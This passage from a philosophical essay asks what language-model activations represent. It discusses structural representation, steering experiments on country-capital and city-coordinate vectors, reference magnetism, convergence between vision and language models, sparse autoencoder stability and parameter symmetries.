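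Paweł Gładziejewski bases a similar account on ordinary maps. Facchin lists its four conditions in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*: a structural representation resembles its target in structure, its user can exploit the resemblance, it can stand in for the target when nothing connects the two causally, and its failures can reveal that it is wrong. In 2017, Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued that the resemblance is causally relevant to success. On an interventionist view of causation, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second, so even a resemblance as abstract as one between a brain and a distant place can be causally relevant. The match between the vectors and the roads meets this condition.

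Miłkowski has since made the requirements stricter. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, count a mechanism as representational only if it can evaluate information, for instance by comparing several sources and detecting an inconsistency. A typewriter fails this test because it responds to keystrokes but not to whether the typed sentence is accurate. The delivery network would fail too, unless it also compared its distances with something like the lorry's mileage. Their definition of correspondence requires only that some items of the two structures match to some degree, so which target is selected depends mostly on the mechanism.

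### Sensitivity to relations among vectors

Many experiments show that changing an activation changes a network's output. Williams points out that structural representation also requires later processing to respond to relations between activations. It is not obvious how later processing could do this, because the vectors for "Lima" and "Paris" may come from different inputs, in which case the network never has both at once.

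Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads provide the missing operation. An attention head compares vectors at different positions in a text by multiplying them, and the result determines how much each position affects the others. The network can therefore use the relation between two vectors in its computations. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress their input into a single hidden state and have no operation for comparing vectors in this way.

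In an early experiment, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, for the capital of Poland and decoded its top prediction after each layer. The prediction was "Poland" until layer 19, where a feed-forward network added a vector *o* that changed it to "Warsaw". They then gave the model strings of unrelated words that it would normally continue with the name of another country, such as "China", and replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with *o*.

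Across 248 countries and territories, this intervention raised the correct capital from roughly tenth to third place among the model's predictions. The capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, but the intervention had no real effect in about 37%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned a strong link between some of the less familiar countries and their capitals. A similar vector for capitalising words made the correct answer the top prediction in 53.5% of cases and had no effect in only 4%. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

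Adding the same vector works for many countries only if they all stand in roughly the same relation to their capitals in activation space. The experiment is therefore limited evidence of sensitivity to a relation. Williams speculates that a model shown the pair France and Paris might calculate the offset between their vectors and apply it to Poland, but nobody had shown that the model does this.

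More recent work examines whole arrangements of vectors. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits one curved surface to a model's activations and another to its output probabilities. Moving activations along the first surface moved the outputs along the second. Pushing activations in a straight line took them off the first surface and produced unnatural outputs. The same link appeared in several tasks and types of model, including a video model whose internal geometry corresponded to physical dynamics.

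Other experiments test spatial relations in language models. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), pushing activations one way along a probe's directions raised the probability of the correct word, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on a task of executing spatial programs. Removing unrelated features had a negligible effect.

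These results make it hard to deny that later processing uses the geometry. But a network that responds to the distance between two vectors does so whatever the vectors represent, so this response does not determine what they represent. Evidence for that has to come from the network's success at its task.

### Pushing activations towards the truth

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes showed that a model's activations match geography, and other researchers soon tested whether later layers use this match. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from layer 12 of GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They then gave the model a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and adjusted the activation for the name in 80 steps before the later layers completed the sentence.

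The model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points when the steps brought the probe's reading closer to the city's true coordinates, and fell almost to zero when they took it further away. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better match could not help much because the model was already close to its best performance, and that the drop shows that the model uses spatial information.

The collapse might instead have occurred because steps away from the truth produce an activation unlike any the later layers normally receive, whether or not those layers use it as a map. For a linear probe that reads one coordinate, each step towards the truth multiplies the error by 1 − *c*, and each step away multiplies it by 1 + *c*, where *c* depends on the size of the probe's weights. If *c* were 0.05, 80 steps towards the truth would shrink the error to about 2% of its original size, while 80 steps away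 would make it about 50 times larger. An error of 10 degrees of longitude would then become 500 degrees, which is not a valid longitude.

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller, more specific test. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then pushed the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The scores moved in the direction expected if the network used the coordinates, but not enough to change the classifier's answer.

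Williams also thinks the experiment should have measured success by how probable GPT-Neo's answers were, not by whether they were true, because GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. He adds that Chen and colleagues varied only the match with real geography, though the match with word statistics might have had a larger effect.

### Varying two matches separately

Williams proposes an experiment to compare the two. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and measure the effect on the model's success. They would then do the same for the statistical relation between the words. If the model exploits the match with the real relation, improving that match should help more in at least one layer than improving the match with the statistics. Weakening it should also do more harm than weakening the match with the statistics.

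The experiment is possible only if the two relations differ. Williams suggests that they do for Australia and Nigeria, whose names may appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Success would be measured by the probability of the model's outputs in ordinary text if it was trained only on prediction, and by whether the outputs are true if it was trained to give true answers.

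However, a defender of the statistical interpretation could choose a better rival structure, based on statistics about complete phrases instead of simple co-occurrence. "Sydney" may be the city name that appears most often near "Australia", but "Canberra" is probably the most common continuation of "the capital of Australia is". Phrase statistics therefore match the real capitals much more closely, which makes it harder to vary the two structures separately.

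Barenholtz's results suggest that places pose the same difficulty. He removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from static word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variation, but the R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. The parts of the activations that match geography are thus largely the parts that match word statistics, so intervening on one match would usually affect the other. Karkada and colleagues describe a link between distance and word statistics that would explain this overlap.

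Artificial text makes the separation easier. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, generated sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which are processes with hidden states like those in Shai and colleagues' experiment. The probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states form a list η, called a belief state. The probabilities of the next letter are then

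*p* = η*M*

where each row of *M* contains the letter probabilities for one hidden state. Different beliefs can lead to the same *p*. For example, two states might both emit F or Q with equal probability, although one always leads to F on the following step and the other always leads to Q. A system that tracked only *p* would miss this difference.

Balcells and colleagues gave 20,000-letter sequences from 40 such processes to six language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and did very badly when the researchers shuffled the beliefs. The activations contained more information about beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could account for, roughly as theory predicts for each process. This surplus disappeared in one family of processes where the beliefs and the probabilities are equivalent.

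They also intervened on the part of the activations the probes had identified. Targeted changes left the predictions about as accurate as the unaltered model's, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is better evidence of success relevance than the GPT-Neo experiment, because it shows that a model can predict text by tracking the states of the process that generates it. Still, a belief state summarises what the letters so far imply about all later letters, so a critic could call it a long-range statistic of the text. The processes only emit letters, so there is no independent fact, such as the location of a government, on which the two descriptions could differ.

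### When Poland's capital moves to Kraków

Williams imagines a case in which they do disagree. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first. Most people still complete "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model trained before the move. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on its task.

| What counts as success | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
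|---|---|---|
| The most probable continuation in human text | Success | Failure |
| A true answer | Failure | Success |
| An answer that reviewers who missed the news would approve | Success | Failure |

If the model's task is to predict text, the fact that it matches the words people use still explains its success. But if its task is to give true answers, "Warsaw" is a failure, and the natural explanation is that the model's vectors no longer match the real relation between countries and capitals.

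Williams acknowledges that the task alone does not settle whether a model uses real geography as a step towards predicting text or relies on word statistics throughout. A model that uses geography might, for example, continue a story about someone who is bad at the subject by starting from the true capital and then adjusting its answer. To find out which a model does, Williams wants to combine an account of the task with an experiment on the model's internal states.

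To decide what the task is, he turns to Shea's account of success. Shea holds that an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped establish or maintain the behaviour that produces it. They can do this through natural selection, by helping an individual survive, or through learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. A frog that catches a small black pellet has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs usually do.

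For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. During pre-training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the next token in a real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It does not penalise a false continuation that matches the text. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. Reviewers often prefer an answer because it is true or helpful. Williams concludes that truth can then be one of the causes of the model's behaviour, and so part of its standard of success.

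The last row of the table shows a limit to this conclusion. If reviewers had not heard about the move, they would reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków", because their feedback depends on the facts only through what they believe. When reviewers check answers against reliable sources, their beliefs usually match the facts, but feedback from people who cannot check an answer may train a model to say what those people find plausible.

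In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined two models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 stages of training. For each of 12 concepts, such as part of speech or type of noun, they found the directions in activation space that a probe uses to read the concept. They then measured how much of the prediction error's sensitivity to activations lay in those directions. If the directions make up 1% of the dimensions but contain 4% of the sensitivity, the score is log₂ 4, or 2. They subtracted the score for a control task with random labels to get a measure called Concept Energy.

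Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that the pressure to predict text often acts on a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to decode, which is the kind of history Shea's account requires. But the error depends only on tokens, so the measure cannot show whether training favoured a match with things in the world or with the words for them.

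### Objections and replies

Facchin argues that philosophers use "structural representation" for at least four things. One is a map-like vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of a single target. Another is a simulation, in which changes in a computer's states mirror changes in the target, as when a program subtracts sales from a shop's stock. He also separates the question of why something is a representation at all from why it represents one target rather than another. On his reading, Gładziejewski's four conditions answer only the first question. We might therefore know that a network satisfies them and still not know whether it represents places or text about places.

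This calls for care in applying the theory to networks. A network produces most of its vectors for a thousand cities on different occasions, so they are not parts of a single map. But the objection does not undermine the requirement that success depend on the match, because we can ask what a match explains whether the vehicle is a map, a simulation or a set of vectors.

Another objection is that if use alone determined what a network represents, nothing would count as misuse. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives the example of someone trying to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. The map still represents Lisbon, so current use alone cannot determine its target. The two valleys with identical layouts make the problem harder, because there the misuse would succeed. If the network trained on the first valley's logs directed lorries in the second, every delivery would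 arrive. Shea can reply that the first valley is still the target, since success there shaped the network. If drivers in the second valley kept using the network because it worked for them, its target might gradually change.

Ruyant prefers to say that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and he concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions that their makers constructed. He is asking what a whole model represents for its users, so its individual vectors could still represent cities even if he is right.

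The same task can also be described in more than one way. The frog's habit persisted because it caught flies, but also because it caught nutritious objects, and Williams does not choose between these descriptions. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding avoids the problem in her account of representation in language models. She counts a model as using a state if intervening on that state makes the model do worse on some measure of performance, and according to Williams, she is content for researchers to stipulate the task. This is practical, but the target may change with the researcher's choice of task. Williams's appeal to training history makes the choice less arbitrary, although it does not always leave a single description.

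The permutation argument applies again if we permute the outputs along with the targets. Suppose we again pair places with numbers, let the model's words refer to those numbers, and define a relation that holds between two numbers exactly when "is the capital of" holds between their places. The model then names the right number under the new interpretation exactly when it names the right capital under the old one, so its success at the new task depends on its match with the numbers just as its success at the old task depends on its match with the cities.

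One correct reply is that success is a physical matter that our interpretation cannot change. A lorry burns fuel on roads, and reviewers look up cities in an atlas. But varying the targets does not rule out the numbers. If Poland's capital moves to Kraków, the "capital" of Poland's number changes too, because we defined it that way. Williams's experiment can separate cities from word statistics because the two sometimes differ, but the numbers always match the cities, so it cannot tell those apart.

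A better reply appeals to what explains the model's success. When a government moves to Kraków, officials, newspapers and eventually reviewers respond to the move, not to the corresponding change among the numbers. Anyone who used the numbers to explain the model's success would have to translate them back into cities to say why a reviewer approved an answer. A theory of use can exclude the numbers on this ground, but it then needs a reason to treat the relation among cities as what explains success and the relation among numbers as a mere copy.

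## Natural targets and convergence between models

A pushed-forward relation holds exactly when the original does, but it takes longer to define. To define the "latitude" of a number, we need ordinary latitude and a list that pairs numbers with places. For Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the list would have 39,585 entries. David Lewis thought that differences like this help to determine what words refer to. If they also help to determine what vectors represent, defenders of a theory of use have a reason to say that the relation among places explains a network's success and that the relation among numbers is a copy.

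### Green and grue

Lewis adapted the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one himself. Most of the things we could refer to are miscellaneous, like Lewis's example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other things and classes mark real similarities, and Lewis held that these are more eligible to be referents. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism.

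The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows why such a view might be needed. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Everything people have so far correctly called green is also grue. Past use of "green" therefore fits both classes, yet "green" does not mean grue. Lewis can explain this by saying that green things are the more natural class.

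Naturalness does not always win, however. As Lewis points out, "grue" is a word of our language too, and it refers to grue things because Goodman defined it that way. The correct interpretation has to strike a balance. Lewis gives no formula, but we can think of it as the interpretation *I* that maximises

*F*(*I*) − λ*C*(*I*)

where *F* measures how well *I* fits the way people use their words, *C* measures how long a definition we need to reach its referents from the most natural properties, and λ is a positive weight. The second term works like the penalty on large weights in a probe. For the word "green", the two classes have the same *F* so far, and green has the lower *C*. For the word "grue", choosing green would lower *C* but make Goodman's definition false, so grue wins unless λ is very large.

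Lewis thought the weight was vague, which would leave some words slightly indeterminate. But the exact weight hardly matters for permuted interpretations. If fit depends only on which sentences are true, a permutation leaves *F* unchanged, so any positive λ favours the interpretation with the shorter definitions. This rules out the scheme that maps London to Everest. It does much less to rule out Quine's alternatives to rabbits, because Lewis admits that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

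### Who decides what is natural

The length of a definition depends on the vocabulary we start with. Goodman also defined "bleen" by exchanging the two colours in the definition of "grue". Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Lewis avoids this problem by starting from the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural than these because their definitions are longer.

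Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are elite, so physicalists should accept the idea. This is a good reply for mass and charge, but nobody has defined "latitude" in terms of properties like these. We can still say that latitude is more natural than its copy among numbers, since the obvious definition of the copy contains the definition of latitude. But we can't tell whether the distance between two cities is more natural than how often their names occur together. We therefore can't use naturalness to determine whether a model represents places or text about places.

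Mary Kate McGowan argued in 2001 that people's interests, not the world, make some properties privileged. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (2019), a study of Lewis's letters, reports Lewis's reply. If our thoughts make properties privileged, those thoughts must already have fairly definite content, and Lewis believed that they could have it only if some properties were already privileged. The reply works only if nothing else gives thoughts their content. Someone who thinks that causal history or use does so can agree with McGowan without circular reasoning. An objective ranking of properties would also leave open why we should care about it, a question Dasgupta raises with his rival to naturalness.

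A more basic doubt is whether naturalness belongs in a theory of reference at all, since it concerns only the candidates for reference, not their connection to the speaker or the network. The two valleys with identical layouts are equally natural, so naturalness cannot determine which one a network represents. And a network that sorts imports by customs code may represent those codes even though they are accidents of trade history.

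Naturalness is most useful when several candidate referents satisfy the other constraints equally well. For example, it favours a village as the referent over the mixed category of text and pictures about the village. Contrary to Schwarz's reading, Lewis's letters suggest that he accepted reference magnetism and still defended it in 2001. By then he had conceded to Barry Taylor that he could not force Putnam to accept it, and he was content to call the dispute a draw.

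### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more practical way to find natural relations may be to see which ones different networks learn independently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of things. Images and captions are like two sets of shadows, and Huh and colleagues think that better networks recover more about the events behind them.

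They measure agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose we give *n* pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item *i*, let *N*ₐ(*i*) be the *k* items whose vectors are closest to its own in the first model, and let *N*ᵦ(*i*) be the *k* closest in the second. The score is

*m* = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*

which is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It is 1 if they always agree. For unrelated models it averages *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 when *k* is 10 and *n* is 1,024. The researchers supply the pairing of pictures with captions, as they do for a probe.

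Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar neighbours. They also compared language models with vision models on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Overlap with the vision model DINOv2 also rose with the language models' scores on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference.

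They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Consider a contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Its error is lowest when the inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant,

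*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)]

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so the vision model and the language model have the same table *K* to learn. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one, so the argument holds strictly only in the idealised world. They still found that the co-occurrence of colours in images gives roughly the same arrangement as the co-occurrence of colour words in text.

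### Measuring the agreement again

Later researchers asked how much of this agreement came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are. One is width. If two models produce unrelated random vectors with *d*₁ and *d*₂ dimensions, the expected sum of the squared covariances between their dimensions is

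*d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1)

rather than zero, and some measures mistake this for similarity. The other is depth. Researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while two 30-layer models offer 900, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions relative to the pictures many times and recalculated the best score each time. This gave them a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then replaced each raw score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below τ.

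Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a measure that compares the models' entire tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.86 with language ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, while for a measure based on nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

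Measured agreement between vision and language models also depends on the number of items compared. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. A car's nearest neighbour could then be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well. When the nearest 1% of items counted as neighbours, the vision-language score stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

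Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the trend partly continues on some older tests. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that the trend still holds for newer models, provided the captions are good. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.46 with agreement on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, but at 0.66 with agreement on detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

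| Comparison, with ten neighbours | Number of items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 1,024 | about 0.01 |
| Best vision–language pair in Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 and OpenLlama in Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| The same two models | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Vision and language on good captions in Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind in Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

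Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results support the trend but do not show that models agree about fine detail. Agreement about broad categories is also far from an isomorphism. We could swap the vectors for two similar cars and hardly change the score.

### Different seeds, different features

If networks had natural parts, we might expect repeated attempts to find them to give the same answer. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector *h* from a large stock of directions *e*₁, *e*₂, … called features:

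*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant vector and only a few of the numbers *z* are not zero for any one input. Researchers then look for a description of what each feature responds to.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize similarity within the pairs, and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity within its pair was at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

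Some features that only one autoencoder found were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful division of activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstructed vectors and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. The unstable features also tended to lie in a region of activation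 space that recurred from run to run, though their directions within it differed. The 75% figure may be higher partly because these autoencoders had fewer features, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders overlap more.

These experiments do not contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because the seeds varied the autoencoder and not the language model. Nearest neighbours also don't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every vector with the same neighbours. But the experiments are evidence against treating any single autoencoder's features as natural parts of a network. A method that gives different answers on different runs cannot reliably recover a true set of features, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues, although a method that always gives the same answer could still be wrong.

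### What agreement between models can show

The case for natural targets assumes that models develop similar representations because they have learned the same structure in the world. The similarity might instead come from how people build them. Two language models usually have similar architectures, are trained to predict the next token, and share much of their training text. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a simple type of network whose representations can converge perfectly, even though most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not have matching representations. In that case, the data alone cannot explain the convergence, which must also depend on which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

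The items used in a comparison also affect its result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) suggests that models and their capacity do not fully explain agreement, since a representation also depends on the data we give the model. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice of items determines which distinctions a comparison tests. For instance, comparing models only on holiday photographs could not reveal a disagreement about chemistry.

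Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence of a shared source than agreement between two language models, because the first pair has less in common. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories.

Even if we could exclude all these explanations, agreement between models would not show which of several isomorphic targets they represent, just as the match between English and Danish vectors did not show that either set was about dogs. If two models share a structure, every target that fits one also fits the other, so finding more models that agree would not exclude any of those targets. For example, the networks trained on the two valleys agree perfectly but represent different valleys.

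Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that vision and language models will converge because a one-to-one relabelling of events leaves the table *K* unchanged. For the same reason, we cannot tell from *K* whether a model represents events, pictures of them, captions or numbers assigned to them. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from Fodor's work on error. They argue that agreement between models is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They add that we cannot say what those structures represent without an account of what they do.

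Agreement between separately trained models is still evidence that learners can extract the shared relation from data. It also shows that the relation is not just a product of one model's vectors. Even random vectors for a thousand places match some relation among the places, but a new set of random vectors would match an unrelated one.

This also counts against the numbers we paired with places. A model trained on arithmetic textbooks could learn that 7 is prime and that 8 comes after it, but it couldn't learn from those books which place we had paired with 7. We would therefore have no reason to expect such models to converge on the numbers' "latitudes".

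Learnability and causal history together exclude numbers as what a model represents more convincingly than learnability does alone. A critic of the argument from learnability could print an atlas with a number in place of every name, and models trained on it would learn the relation among the numbers as easily as other models learn the relation among places. But the critic would have to copy the distances from the places, so this objection works only if we ignore where the data came from.

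Learnability is not the same as naturalness in Lewis's sense. His most natural properties include mass and charge, whereas vision and language models agree best about everyday categories. Models may also agree because all networks share a bias towards simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues themselves propose as a cause of convergence. For example, models trained before 2100 will have seen nothing that is green but not grue, and this bias may be why they all treat new green things like the old ones, if they do. A defender of natural structure can reply that such a bias would seldom succeed on new data unless the world had similar regularities. The correlation between agreement and performance gives this reply some support, although the correlation varies with the test and the captions.

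Comparing vision models with language models is most informative about whether models represent the world or only text. A camera can record a dog without anyone describing it, so if a model trained on photographs and a model trained on text both place dogs near wolves, the similarity more likely comes from the animals than from the statistics of the words "dog" and "wolf". For now, this argument applies mainly to broad categories. It does not show that a language model's map of cities represents the cities, because the experiments compared pictures with captions, not vectors with locations.

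## Why symmetries of a network's weights are a different matter

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the network's output. Researchers call this kind of change a parameter symmetry.

Parameter symmetries are easy to confuse with the permutation argument because both change one thing while keeping another fixed. A parameter symmetry changes a network's weights, and usually its activations, but preserves its output for every input. The permutation argument keeps the weights, activations and outputs fixed and changes only what we take the activations to represent.

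### Reordering, scaling and inserted matrices

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known symmetries. The simplest appear in a network with one hidden layer of *n* units, which computes

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁σ(*w*₁ · *x*) + *a*₂σ(*w*₂ · *x*) + … + *a*ₙσ(*w*ₙ · *x*)

where *w*ᵢ contains the incoming weights of unit *i*, *a*ᵢ is its outgoing weight, and σ is the activation function that each unit applies to its input. The order of terms in a sum makes no difference, so we can reorder the units in any of *n*! ways.

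Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*), and so

(*a*/*c*) ReLU(*cw* · *x*) = *a* ReLU(*w* · *x*).

We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights by *c* and divide its outgoing weight by *c* without affecting the output.

Attention heads allow more freedom. To compare two positions in a text, a head multiplies the vector *x* at one of them by a matrix *Q* to get a query, and the vector *y* at the other by a matrix *K* to get a key. The inner product of the query and the key is the head's score for that pair. If *M* is any invertible matrix, we can replace *Q* with *QM* and *K* with *K*(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ, because

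(*xQM*)(*yK*(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = *xQMM*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*y*ᵀ = (*xQ*)(*yK*)ᵀ.

Some architectures restrict this freedom, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out. For example, rotary position encodings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This puts a rotation between *M* and its inverse, and only some matrices *M* still cancel.

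For some networks, the known symmetries account for every way of computing the same function. Under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their units and in matching changes of sign. The known symmetries of ReLU networks don't account for every case. For example, the unit ReLU(*ax* + *b*) outputs zero for every *x* if *a* is 0 and *b* is either 0 or −1, but no positive scaling turns one of these settings into the other.

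### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network receives the positions of two lorries on a straight road, in kilometres, and outputs the distance between them:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

The first hidden unit is active when the first lorry is ahead, and the second unit is active when the second lorry is ahead. We can compare the hidden vectors for three inputs before and after applying two symmetries.

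| Network | Vector for (5, 2) | Vector for (3, 2) | Vector for (2, 3) | Nearest neighbour of (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Units swapped | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Second unit's incoming weights × 4, outgoing weight ÷ 4 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (5, 2) |

All three networks output 3, 1 and 1. Swapping the units preserves every distance between the vectors, but scaling one unit changes some of them and gives the input (3, 2) a different nearest neighbour.

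We can instead change the targets by keeping the original network and the table's first row unchanged, but saying that the inputs are the readings of two thermometers. The first hidden unit then represents how much warmer the first thermometer is, and the output represents the difference in temperature.

Wider networks allow much larger changes in geometry. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of symmetries affects hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. (A feature here is one unit's activity across all the inputs.) For example, we could add a third unit to the lorry network with very large incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. It would dominate the distances between hidden vectors but have no effect on the output.

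Theiss and colleagues describe a network's geometry by a table of inner products between its hidden vectors, and compare two networks by correlating their tables. They show that networks with the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables, and that networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. If the inputs have enough dimensions, as images usually do, we can bring the correlation between a ReLU network's table and any reference table, such as one from brain recordings, arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the network's function. For 100 images, 4,949 more hidden units than the smallest equivalent network has are enough.

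This weakens Huh and colleagues' suggestion that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If models grow along with the tasks, as Theiss and colleagues observe, the number of available representations need not shrink. Something about training or architecture must also limit which representations models learn.

### Privileged bases

The coordinates of an activation vector depend on the choice of axes, called a basis. A basis is privileged if the network's operations treat its axes differently from other directions. ReLU makes a basis privileged because it acts on each coordinate separately.

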